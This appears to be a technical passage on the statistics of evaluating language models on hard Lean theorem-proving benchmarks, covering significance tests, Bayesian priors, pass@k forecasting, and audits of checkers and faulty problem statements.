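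(64 × 63 × 62 × 61) / (128 × 127 × 126 × 125) = 0.060.

The chance is 0.248 for the problem with two correct proofs and 0.5 for the problem with one. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.0074. Doubling that, because the gap could have favored either model, gives about 0.015.

Both figures, 0.25 and 0.015, are correct, but the two tests allow for different kinds of luck. The test on attempts, which gives 0.015, treats the 100 problems as fixed and allows only for luck in the models' outputs. Its result is good evidence that o3 has a higher success rate on at least one of these problems. The test over problems, which gives 0.25, also allows for luck in which problems the benchmark contains. FATE-H may happen to include three that suit o3, and another 100 might include three that suit Claude Sonnet 4. The 0.25 is the relevant figure for someone choosing a model to prove theorems from a different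 algebra textbook.

The 0.015 is for a pair picked because it showed a gap, so a fairer test takes all five general models together. On FATE-H, o3 found all seven proofs and the other four models found none. If all five had the same success rate on each problem, the chance that a single model would produce all seven proofs is about 1 in 17,000. So o3 has a small but real advantage over the other general models on these problems. Comparing o3 with the specialized provers in this way would require knowing which problems each of them solved, and the published scores don't show that.

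### More problems or more attempts

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between adding problems and adding attempts. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a benchmark's average success rate into two parts. For N problems with n attempts each,

variance = τ²/N + w/(N × n).

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between problems, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the random variation of single attempts within a problem. More attempts per problem shrink only the w term, while more problems shrink both terms.

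We can estimate both parts only roughly from o3's results on FATE-H, because the estimates depend on three solved problems. o3's average success rate is 0.11%. For these 100 problems, the standard error of that figure is 0.04 percentage points, all from luck in individual attempts. For a wider population of problems, it is 0.071 points. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 problems would lower the 0.071 only to 0.058, while doubling the number of problems, with 64 attempts at each, would lower it to 0.050.

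Using the 6,400 attempts on 6,400 different problems would be the most efficient way to estimate a population average, with a standard error of 0.041. But one attempt per problem can't give a pass@64, and someone would have to write 6,400 problems. Problems like FATE's take experts a lot of work, so running more attempts is usually much easier than writing more problems.

A common error is to treat each attempt as if it came from a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5. As they added attempts, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, while the correct one leveled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

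When estimating a model's expected score on a fixed benchmark, the value of more attempts depends on how the successes are spread across problems. If the model always solves the same three of the 100 problems and never any others, every run gives 3%, and more attempts add no information. If the expected score of 3% instead comes from a 0.048% chance of success per attempt on every problem, a single run could easily give anything from 0% to 6%, and more attempts make the estimate much more precise.

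When there are no successes, the upper bounds show the same trade-off. This table assumes that the larger tests also produce none:

| Quantity | 100 problems, 64 attempts each | 100 problems, 640 attempts each | 1,000 problems, 64 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one chosen problem | 4.6% | 0.47% | 4.6% |
| Average success rate on the problems tested | 0.047% | 0.0047% | 0.0047% |
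| Pass@64 in the wider population | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.30% |

### How much the prior decides at zero

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test, and update it with the results to get a *posterior*. For success rates, the usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, which works as if the model had already made a successes and b failures. After c correct attempts out of n, the posterior mean is

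(a + c) / (a + b + n).

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible in advance.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025, ICLR 2026) proposes replacing pass@k with a posterior mean and its standard deviation. The researchers ran 11 models up to 80 times on four sets of mathematics contest problems and checked how soon each method settled on the final ranking of the models. On one set, their method needed about 44 runs on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. On another, it needed 27, compared with 49. With a uniform prior, their method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy does.

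A uniform prior on each problem's success rate badly distorts the estimates when successes are rare. For 0 of 64 on every FATE-X problem, it gives an average success rate of 1/66, or 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. That is over 30 times the exact upper bound of 0.047%. At that rate, a model would on average produce 97 correct proofs in 6,400 attempts, but each model produced none.

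Hariri and colleagues give each problem its own uniform prior, which in effect adds one imaginary success per problem. This hardly matters on a contest where models solve half the problems, but on FATE-H it gives o3 100 imaginary successes on top of its seven real ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 100 on top of none. The models' estimated success rates are then 1.62% and 1.52%, and the formula gives only 69% confidence that o3 is better. The test on attempts, which used no prior, gave much stronger evidence from the same data.

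One could instead assume that all 100 problems share a single success rate and put a uniform prior on it. The posterior mean for FATE-X is then 1/6,402, or 0.016%, about a hundredth of the other estimate. But assuming that all the problems are equally hard is also unrealistic. For pass@k, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model, which estimates from the data how much success rates vary between problems. Such a model would help little on FATE-X, because results without a single success contain almost no information about that variation.

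The shape of the prior matters even for one problem. These are the results of three priors after 64 failures:

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), more weight near 0% and 100% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.1, 1), most weight near 0% | 0.15% | 0.9% |

When c = 0, the numerator of the posterior mean is a, which the evaluator chose before the test. If the model had solved the problem in 32 of its 64 attempts, all three priors would have given a mean between 49% and 50%.

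Bayesian methods allow direct statements about probability, which many readers want. Following Bowyer and colleagues, we can put a uniform prior on each model's population pass@64. Given that o3 solved three problems and Claude Sonnet 4 solved none, the probability that o3's population pass@64 is higher is then 94%. That sounds more decisive than the p-value of 0.25 from the test over problems, partly because the p-value counts gaps in either direction, and partly because the uniform prior makes a pass@64 of 90% as plausible in advance as one of 1%.

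The prior matters just as much when judging whether the model can solve a problem at all. Suppose someone believes, before the test, that there is a 50% chance a certain problem is impossible for the model. If they consider all success rates equally likely when the problem is possible, 64 failures should make them 98.5% sure that it is impossible. If they instead expect a success rate of about 0.1% when the problem is possible, which is realistic for a very hard problem, the same 64 failures should make them only 52% sure.

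## Predicting results at more attempts than were run

FATE tested models with 64 attempts per problem. The standard estimator gives pass@k only up to the number of attempts drawn per problem, so predicting the models' scores at 1,024 or 10,000 attempts requires extrapolation. The prediction depends on the spread of success rates, meaning how many of the problems the model solves at each rate.

A pass@64 of 3% on 100 problems could come from a model that always solves the same three problems and never solves the others, or from one that has a 0.048% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. With more attempts, the first model stays at 3%, while the second reaches a pass@1,024 of 39% and a pass@10,000 of 99%.

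The reason is that extra attempts help only on problems within a certain range of difficulty:

| Success rate p | pass@64 | pass@1,024 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 9.7% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 64 to 1,024 mainly adds solved problems with success rates between about one in 1,024 and one in 64. The model often fails all 64 attempts at these problems, so a 64-attempt test gives little information about how many there are.

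### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Much of the research on forecasting uses data from *Large Language Monkeys*, a paper by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind. The paper sampled 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets of 128 to 140 problems. The sets contained grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), harder math word problems (MATH), theorems to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), and programming contest problems (CodeContests).

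Some models that solved almost nothing in one attempt did much better with thousands. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, had a pass@1 of 0.02% on CodeContests and a pass@10,000 of 7.1%, or 10 problems out of 140. With 64 attempts per problem, it would have produced about two correct programs among 8,960. If Gemma-2B had been equally likely to solve every problem, its pass@10,000 would have been about 86%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a few problems.

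Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. After 64 attempts, they would have been hard to tell apart from Gemma-2B. Yet on MATH, one of the smallest Pythia models went from a pass@1 of 0.27% to a pass@10,000 of 57%.

Most of the curves roughly followed a formula with two constants:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)).

In other words, the negative logarithm of pass@k follows a *power law*, so it shrinks by the same factor each time k is multiplied by ten, and the constant b sets how quickly it shrinks. The fit was poor in some cases, especially on the Lean theorems, which are the closest of the four sets to FATE. The researchers also noticed that models from the same family have similarly shaped curves. Each model in a family needs about the same multiple of attempts to get from one given score to a given higher one. A developer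 could therefore forecast one model's curve from that of another model in its family, but only if the model being forecast has already solved something.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because, on a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the problems with success rates near zero.

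Write f(p) for the density of success rates over the problems. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

1. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). This is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k, so for large k only the shape of f near zero matters.
2. Suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately C × p^(b − 1). If b = 1, the density is flat there. If b is smaller than 1, problems pile up toward zero.
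3. Substituting u = kp turns the integral into C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du. The remaining integral is a constant, Γ(b), so the unsolved share is about C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

When the unsolved share is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of pass@k, so both follow the same power law. As a check, if success rates are spread uniformly from 0% to 100%, C and b are both 1, and the formula gives 1/k, while the exact answer is 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the negative logarithm of pass@k follows a power law at large k, then under mild conditions the density must have this shape near zero.

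After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with success rates well above 1/k, so as k grows, the remaining failures come from harder problems. If there are many of these, b is small and the unsolved share falls slowly. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts when b = 1 and 32 times as many when b = 0.2. On MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted values of b from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. The smallest model's fitted curve rises from 0.03% at one attempt to 26% at 10,000, and the largest model's from 1.6% to 87%.

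Some distributions of success rates across problems don't produce a power law. If every success rate is above some positive minimum, the share of unsolved problems falls exponentially once k is large. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. Against one Llama 3 model, every harmful request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

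For FATE, the bigger concern is the opposite exception, a block of problems with a success rate of exactly zero. The derivation assumes there is no such block. If 40% of the problems are impossible for the model, pass@k levels off at 60% and the power law no longer holds. The derivation also describes pass@k when k is so large that the model has solved most of the problems, and a score of 3% is far from that. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard. FATE-X was too hard for all eight models, so there is less reason to expect a power law.

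### Forecasting from a few attempts

The simplest forecast extends the curve: fitting the power-law formula to o3's FATE-H scores at 32 and 64 attempts gives a pass@1,024 of about 8%. But of the three problems o3 proved, it proved one only once. If its success rate on that problem is one in 64, it would fail to prove it in more than a third of 64-attempt runs, and in those runs the same method would forecast about 4%.

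Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why curve fitting is unreliable. The common version they examined fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. This treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single problem with both successes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others. The points also differ in precision, and a power law that holds for large k may not yet be visible at small k. In their tests, the extended line often went above 100%.

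Their alternative is to estimate the spread itself and calculate pass@k from it. They assume that the success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the same family that evaluators use as a prior for a single success rate. Here the data determine α and β. For each candidate pair, one can calculate the probability of the observed success counts, and the method picks the pair that makes this probability largest. The forecast is then

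pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × …, with k factors in all.

The parameter α corresponds to b in the power law. Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on the 10,000-attempt data and on similar jailbreak data. They fitted it to only a small part of the attempts and compared its forecasts with the full results. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a Beta distribution, but only after sorting the observed success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too much weight near zero, so the forecasts for large k were too low.

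We can apply their formula to o3's counts on FATE-H (one, two and four proofs of three problems, and none of the other 97). The best fit is α ≈ 0.02 and β ≈ 19. Here is that forecast beside three others:

| Assumption about o3 on FATE-H | pass@1,024 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three solved problems are possible | 3% | 3% |
| Beta distribution fitted to the counts | 8% | 12% |
| Power-law curve through the scores at k = 32 and 64 | 8% | 15% |
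| The 97 unsolved problems each have a success rate of 0.01% | 12% | 64% |

The middle two rows agree fairly well, but this only weakly confirms them, because both methods assume that success rates fall smoothly toward zero. The last row is also compatible with the data. If each of the 97 unsolved problems had a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, o3 would have had a 54% chance of failing every attempt at all of them.

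DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has the same pass@64 as o3, but the Beta method forecasts a pass@1,024 of only about 5% for it. It found 22 of its 23 proofs on two problems, which suggests a sharper divide between problems it can solve and problems it can't. For FATE-X, where there were no successes, the best fit sets every success rate to zero, so the forecast is 0% for any number of attempts and only repeats the original score.

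Kazdan and colleagues also change how attempts are distributed, giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. This leaves fewer attempts for easy problems, whose exact success rates hardly affect pass@k at large k. The fitting method can handle unequal numbers of attempts because the choice of the next problem depends only on results already seen.

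One simulation used 64 success rates drawn uniformly from 0% to 100% and 256 attempts to forecast pass@1,000. The method's typical error was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with adaptive allocation, compared with 17 and 5 points for the binned method. But a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution, so the method's main assumption was exactly right in this test.

In another simulation, half the problems were impossible and the model solved the other half 30% of the time. With equal allocation, the method couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecasts were too high. Adaptive allocation fixed this quickly because the easy half used few attempts.

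On a benchmark where nearly every problem is hard, adaptive allocation can redistribute few attempts, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge. It would have freed at most 3% of o3's attempts on FATE-H, those made on the three solved problems after the first success on each, and would have changed nothing on FATE-X.

A Beta distribution also poorly describes a benchmark with a block of impossible problems. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, a 2026 workshop paper by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, compares several assumed distributions of success rates on three sets of coding problems. One option, *zero inflation*, adds a parameter for the share of problems with a success rate of exactly zero, which lets a forecast level off below 100%. Verine and colleagues found it particularly informative when many success rates were close to zero. But 64 attempts would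 almost never distinguish an impossible problem from one with a success rate of 0.001%, so the FATE-X data could hardly determine this parameter.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a more flexible spread, a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They tested it on 104 combinations of model and benchmark in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with 80 recorded attempts per problem. They fitted the mixture to a few of the attempts and used it to forecast pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and the average of pass@1 through pass@k. They then compared these forecasts with estimates from all 80 attempts.

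With five attempts per problem and k = 60, the mixture's average error over the two measures ranged from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The shortcut that treats c/n as the true success rate had errors of 13 to 15 points. The mixture's error was lowest on the 3,600-question science benchmark. The statistical criterion for the number of components always selected a single Beta distribution there, so the accuracy didn't come from using more than one component.

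Whenever k was larger than the number of attempts, the mixture was more accurate than the shortcut on average over each group of benchmarks. Much of the gain was in pass^k, though. For the average of pass@1 through pass@k, the error fell only from 3.2 to 2.2 points on one mathematics collection and from 2.4 to 2.1 on the other. When k was no larger than the number of attempts, the standard unbiased estimator was better in every comparison, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using it in that case.

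Their confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on a contest with 30 problems and five attempts at each. Even an average error of two points, which is small for a model that scores 60%, would be most of a model's score on FATE-H.

### Different spreads with identical counts

All of these methods choose a family of spreads and then use the data to pick a member. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that with n attempts per problem, the data alone don't, in general, determine pass@k for any k above n, even if the number of problems is unlimited.

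The chance of exactly c successes in n attempts at a problem with success rate p is C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c). This is a polynomial in p with no power higher than p^n, so its average over the problems depends on the spread only through the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. These are the first n *moments* of the spread. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. The counts determine all of these if k is at most n. If k is larger, they don't determine the averages from p^(n + 1) to p^k, because spreads with the same first n moments can differ in later ones.

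An example with two attempts per problem illustrates this. Suppose model A can't solve a quarter of the problems and solves each of the others with probability 2/3 on each attempt, while model B always solves a quarter of the problems and solves each of the others with probability 1/3 on each attempt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with 0 successes in 2 attempts | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Problems with 1 success | 1/3 | 1/3 |
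| Problems with 2 successes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| pass@2 | 67% | 67% |
| pass@10 | 75% | 99% |

Even with a million problems, a test with two attempts at each couldn't distinguish these models. Adding a third attempt could distinguish them, because model A would solve 22% of the problems on all three attempts and model B would solve 28%.

Singh and Singh construct similar pairs for any n. For n = 64, one pair consists of a uniform spread of success rates and a spread with only finitely many different rates. Both give exactly the same distribution of counts, but for large k the unsolved share follows a power law under the uniform spread and falls exponentially under the other. So the count distribution from 64 attempts can't even establish that the unsolved share follows a power law.

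The theorem applies to problems drawn at random from a population, when the evaluator uses only how many problems had each number of successes. On a fixed benchmark, each problem has its own success rate, which the evaluator could eventually learn by making more attempts at that problem. Adding new problems can't replace those attempts.

There are also exceptions where only one spread of success rates fits the counts, and the most relevant here is when a model solves nothing. If it solved none of an unlimited number of problems, its success rate would have to be zero on all but a negligible share of them. FATE-X has only 100 problems, so its result can't establish that.

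### How wide the ambiguity is in real data

To measure the ambiguity in practice, Singh and Singh reused the 10,000-attempt data and treated each problem's observed success rate as its true rate. They calculated what an evaluator would know after 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such problems, then found the lowest and highest pass@1,000 consistent with that knowledge.

| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 from the full data | Range left open by 16 attempts | Highest unsolved share ÷ lowest |
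|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 1.5 |

Singh and Singh emphasize the ratios in the last column, which range from 1.5 to 2,612. These ratios are misleading for low scores. The largest corresponds to a range of less than eight percentage points in pass@1,000, because nearly all the problems get solved at both ends of the range, but the ratio of 1.5 on CodeContests corresponds to a range of 27 points, with the top more than twice the bottom.

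With 64 attempts instead of 16, the ranges are about 0.2 points wide or less on MATH and almost zero on the other two benchmarks. This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the exact distribution of counts, which would take an unlimited number of problems. FATE also used 64 attempts, but FATE-H and FATE-X have only 100 problems each, so their ranges may not be this narrow.

The results for GSM8K depend on a single problem. Llama-3-70B solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. The hard problem has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the others have practically none. The expected share of the 127 problems in the data that remain unsolved is therefore 0.21%.

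A Beta distribution is smooth, so it can't represent one isolated hard problem. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to the counts that 64 attempts would produce, and it forecast an unsolved share of 0.001%. Even the low end of their 95% interval for the true share, 0.09%, is more than 85 times as high. The forecast of pass@1,000 is still off by only about 0.2 percentage points, because almost every problem is solved.

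On the other three sets of results, the method's forecasts of the unsolved share were 6% to 43% above the best estimates. For CodeContests, the method forecast a pass@1,000 of 28%, but the best estimate was 32%.

That best estimate depends on how we treat problems with no successes. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 problems. If we take the success rate on those 87 to be zero, pass@1,000 is 28.7%. For the comparison with the Beta forecasts, Singh and Singh instead added half a success and half a failure to every problem's count, a common statistical convention. This raises pass@1,000 to 32.2%. The choice changes the result by 3.5 points even though k is only a tenth of the number of attempts.

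### A ceiling for FATE-X

Singh and Singh also derive a cautious bound using only the share of problems that the model failed to solve in n attempts. The bound accounts for the limited number of problems and assumes no particular spread of success rates across them.

For a problem with success rate p, let x be the chance that 64 attempts all fail, (1 − p)^64. The chance that 1,024 attempts all fail is then x^16, since 1,024 is 16 times 64. Because x^16 curves upward as a function of x, Jensen's inequality implies that its average over the problems is at least the 16th power of the average of x. Raising a lower limit for the unsolved share at 64 attempts to the 16th power therefore gives a lower limit for the share at 1,024 attempts.

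On FATE-X, each model solved 0 of 100 problems, and the exact two-sided 95% interval for pass@64 runs from 0% to 3.6%. The unsolved share at 64 attempts is therefore at least 96.4%. A run of 1,024 attempts contains 16 sets of 64, and 96.4% raised to the 16th power is about 55%, so pass@1,024 can be anywhere from 0% to about 45%.

| Attempts per problem | Highest pass@k compatible with 0 of 100 at 64 attempts |
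|---|---|
| 64 | 3.6% |
| 128 | 7.1% |
| 256 | 14% |
| 1,024 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% |

The ceiling nearly doubles when the number of attempts first doubles, and at 10,000 attempts the FATE-X result rules out almost nothing.

A model would reach the 45% ceiling only if it had the same success rate on every problem, about 0.058%, or one success in 1,700 attempts. At that rate, all 6,400 attempts would fail 2.5% of the time, just often enough to stay inside the interval. At the other extreme, every problem would be either impossible or certain to be solved, and more attempts would never raise the score. The problems in FATE-X surely vary in difficulty, so the real pass@1,024 is probably well below 45%. How far below depends on how much the success rate varies between problems, which can't be estimated from 6,400 failures.

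The bound describes the wider population of problems and assumes that the 100 problems are random draws from it, but algebraists picked FATE's problems by hand. The same ceiling holds without that assumption if we ask only about these 100 problems. If their success rates give 6,400 straight failures at least a 2.5% chance, their average pass@1,024 is at most 45%, because the average of non-negative numbers is never below their geometric mean.

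Testing more problems would lower the ceiling as long as the model solved none of them. If the model failed all 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the highest possible pass@1,024 would be 5.7%. This is the theorem's exceptional case, in which having no successes pushes every possible spread toward zero.

A few successes remove that advantage. For o3's three solved problems on FATE-H, the same method allows a pass@1,024 from 0.6% to 76%. Even if testing thousands more problems with 64 attempts each established that o3's pass@64 is exactly 3%, that figure alone would allow a pass@1,024 anywhere from 3% to 39%. These extremes match the example of a model that either always solves three problems or has an equal chance on all 100. The full counts would narrow the range, but generally not to a single value. Measuring pass@1,024 directly on 100 problems would take 102,400 attempts per model,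 16 times as many as FATE used.

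## Checking that the failures and successes are real

The bounds and forecasts so far assume that the checker marked every attempt correctly. When a model has solved three problems or none, a few wrong verdicts can change the whole result. An audit should begin with faults that affect every attempt. A checker that rejects all files of a certain kind can turn any score into zero, while a misstated problem affects only the result for that problem.

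| Step | What to look at | How a fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct solutions, run through the whole process | The checker rejects one |
| 2 | Where outputs end | Many stop at the token limit, in mid-proof |
| 3 | Checking times | Files run out of time without an error message |
| 4 | Error messages | Nearly every file has the same header error |
| 5 | Library version | Rejected files compile under another version |
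| 6 | Problem statements | A counterexample exists, or the assumptions contradict each other |
| 7 | Wrong solutions and random guesses | The checker accepts some |
| 8 | Every accepted attempt | The proof uses a loophole or a misstatement |

### Trying the checker on correct solutions

Evaluators tend to blame the model before they suspect the checker. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers for one suite of programming tasks. Of these, 24 made the checkers reject correct work and two let incorrect work through. In all but one case, the developers had initially blamed the model.

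Submitting correct solutions is an easy way to find defects in the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by language models rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Suites that had first passed a trial on correct programs rejected at most 5%.

A checker can reject a correct answer solely because of its formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compared programs that decide whether two mathematical answers are equal. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of pairs of equivalent answers. When answers were in a LaTeX box, a common format for final answers, checkers accepted between 0% and 75% of them, so a model that always boxes its answers would score zero with the strictest checker.

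FATE's checker accepted thousands of proofs on FATE-M and more than 80 on FATE-H, so it can recognize correct proofs there. On FATE-X it accepted none of 51,200 attempts, so the scores alone can't show that it would have accepted a correct one. FATE-X ran on a different version of Lean, and 38 of its problems contain extra definitions that the model had to copy exactly. One valid proof of any of those 38 problems would test the whole process. If nobody has one, evaluators can keep the definitions and substitute an easy theorem about them.

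### Cut-off proofs, timeouts and headers

On FATE-H, Kimina-Prover's outputs averaged 21,000 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's 17,300, well below the 64k limit. The limit probably didn't affect typical attempts, but the longest ones could have reached it despite these averages. Evaluators can find the outputs that end exactly at the limit and rerun only those attempts with a higher one. A higher limit won't help if the model is stuck in a loop, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes was.

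Timeouts should be counted separately from other failures, because in a log that records only "pass" and "fail", a slow but valid proof looks the same as a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues' classification of errors has no category for files that exceeded FATE's 300-second limit.

For the classification, Lean specialists examined FATE-H attempts in which the model's proof in words was correct but its Lean code failed. There were 71 such attempts from DeepSeek-R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, at most one per problem. Most contained several types of error:

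| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the library, such as citing theorems that don't exist | 70 of 71 | 35 of 39 |
| Misuse of Lean itself, such as wrong syntax or types | 70 of 71 | 36 of 39 |
| Faulty header | 63 of 71 | its outputs had no header |
| Other lapses, such as gaps, repetition or unmatched brackets | 18 of 71 | 19 of 39 |
| Lean proof inconsistent with the proof in words | 0 of 71 | 3 of 39 |

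Of the 71 attempts, 63 had errors in the header, the opening part of a Lean file that loads the library and sets options. Writing a header has nothing to do with algebra, so failures caused by header errors alone would look like a fault in the protocol. Correcting the headers would have rescued at most one attempt, though, because 70 of the 71 also misused the library. Correcting only the library errors would also have rescued at most one, because 70 attempts misused Lean itself. Some of the header errors were harmless, because FATE's script replaced each file's import lines with the standard one before checking.

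Correcting the headers would matter even if it made only one attempt in 71 succeed, because pass@64 needs only one success in 64. If 1% of DeepSeek-R1's 6,400 attempts on FATE-H failed because of the header alone, correcting the headers would have produced 64 valid proofs. A sample of 71 can't rule this out. Among attempts with a correct proof in words, the 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed with correct headers is 6.5%. Compiling all 6,400 files again with the right header would show how many failed for this reason, without any new output from the model.

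### Which version of Lean

Mathlib's developers keep adding theorems and renaming old ones. A model that uses an old name may write a proof that compiles with last year's library but not this year's. Specialists reading the error messages could easily count this as misuse of the library. The checker used version 4.13.0 for FATE-M, 4.16.0 for FATE-H and 4.19.0 for FATE-X, but FATE's standard prompt for general models didn't include the version.

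In *Discussion* (He, 2025), an August 2025 chat thread about FATE, Kim Morrison pointed out that Lean 4.16.0 was more than six months old. Jiang replied that FATE-M and FATE-H were much older than FATE-X. Morrison then found that problem 51 of FATE-H needed a new statement to work in version 4.19.0. Anyone who ran the old file on the newer version could have recorded a failure unrelated to the proof.

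Another user, Junyan Xu, recognized problem 51 as "almost exactly" a theorem already in Mathlib. A model with a library search could solve it by finding that theorem, which would be little evidence of skill in algebra. Morrison also gave Claude Code, an AI coding agent, web search and a FATE-M problem picked more or less at random, and it proved the theorem without further help. According to Morrison, the agent only had to find and combine pieces that were all already in Mathlib.

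Evaluators can detect version problems by compiling the rejected files under several versions of Lean and Mathlib. A misremembered name is a real failure if they are testing whether the model can write working Lean from memory, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do the mathematics.

### Faulty problem statements

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, not including FATE, in 13 overlapping versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of the proven faults concern the use of axioms in a single benchmark, so the total doesn't show a typical error rate.

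Many faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem in the audit is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, since b = a + 2 always works. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the smallest value of the second expression is 5. The theorem is therefore false in Lean, because 1² + 1 is 2, which the second expression never equals.

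To see how such faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and tested two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

The CLEVER benchmark had an even lower published score than FATE-H. In it, a system must write a formal specification of a function, then a program, and prove both correct in Lean. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of 161 problems, or 0.6%. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer AI agents on it and asked them to report tasks that looked impossible, with an argument or a counterexample. The audit found errors in the reference specifications of 80 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Four problems, including one of those 80, were infeasible because of faults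 in other parts of the benchmark. Two of the four depended on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers. With newer models, better tools and more time, the agents completed up to 59 problems by CLEVER's own criterion.

The faulty specifications explain little of the original 0.6%, though. About half the problems were sound, and the earlier systems failed nearly all of those too. If a share d of the problems is unprovable, the score on the rest is the published score divided by 1 − d. Even if half of FATE-H were unprovable, o3's 3% would only become 6%. A score of 0% stays at 0% when evaluators discard problems, but its upper bound rises, for example from 3.0% for 0 of 100 to 5.8% for 0 of 50.

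### How few false acceptances it takes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some programs passed these tests but failed a more thorough set. These false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how much compute is used. Weaker models had a larger share of false acceptances.

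Stroebl and colleagues treated proof checkers as free of false acceptances and worried less about wrong rejections, since a model can try again. They acknowledged that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem, but didn't know whether this happened in practice. It may well happen on CLEVER, where agents wrote specifications for 13 problems that were reasonable readings of the task, but the scoring rejected them all because they differed from the reference.

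Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect attempts. On a problem the model can't solve, every attempt is incorrect, so the measured pass@k will on average be

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a grader has a 0.05% chance of wrongly accepting each failed attempt, a model that couldn't solve a single FATE-H problem would have a pass@64 of 3.2%, about the same as o3's.

As the real success rate falls, false acceptances make up more of the accepted attempts. For f = 0.05%, the shares are:

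| Real success rate | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 83% |

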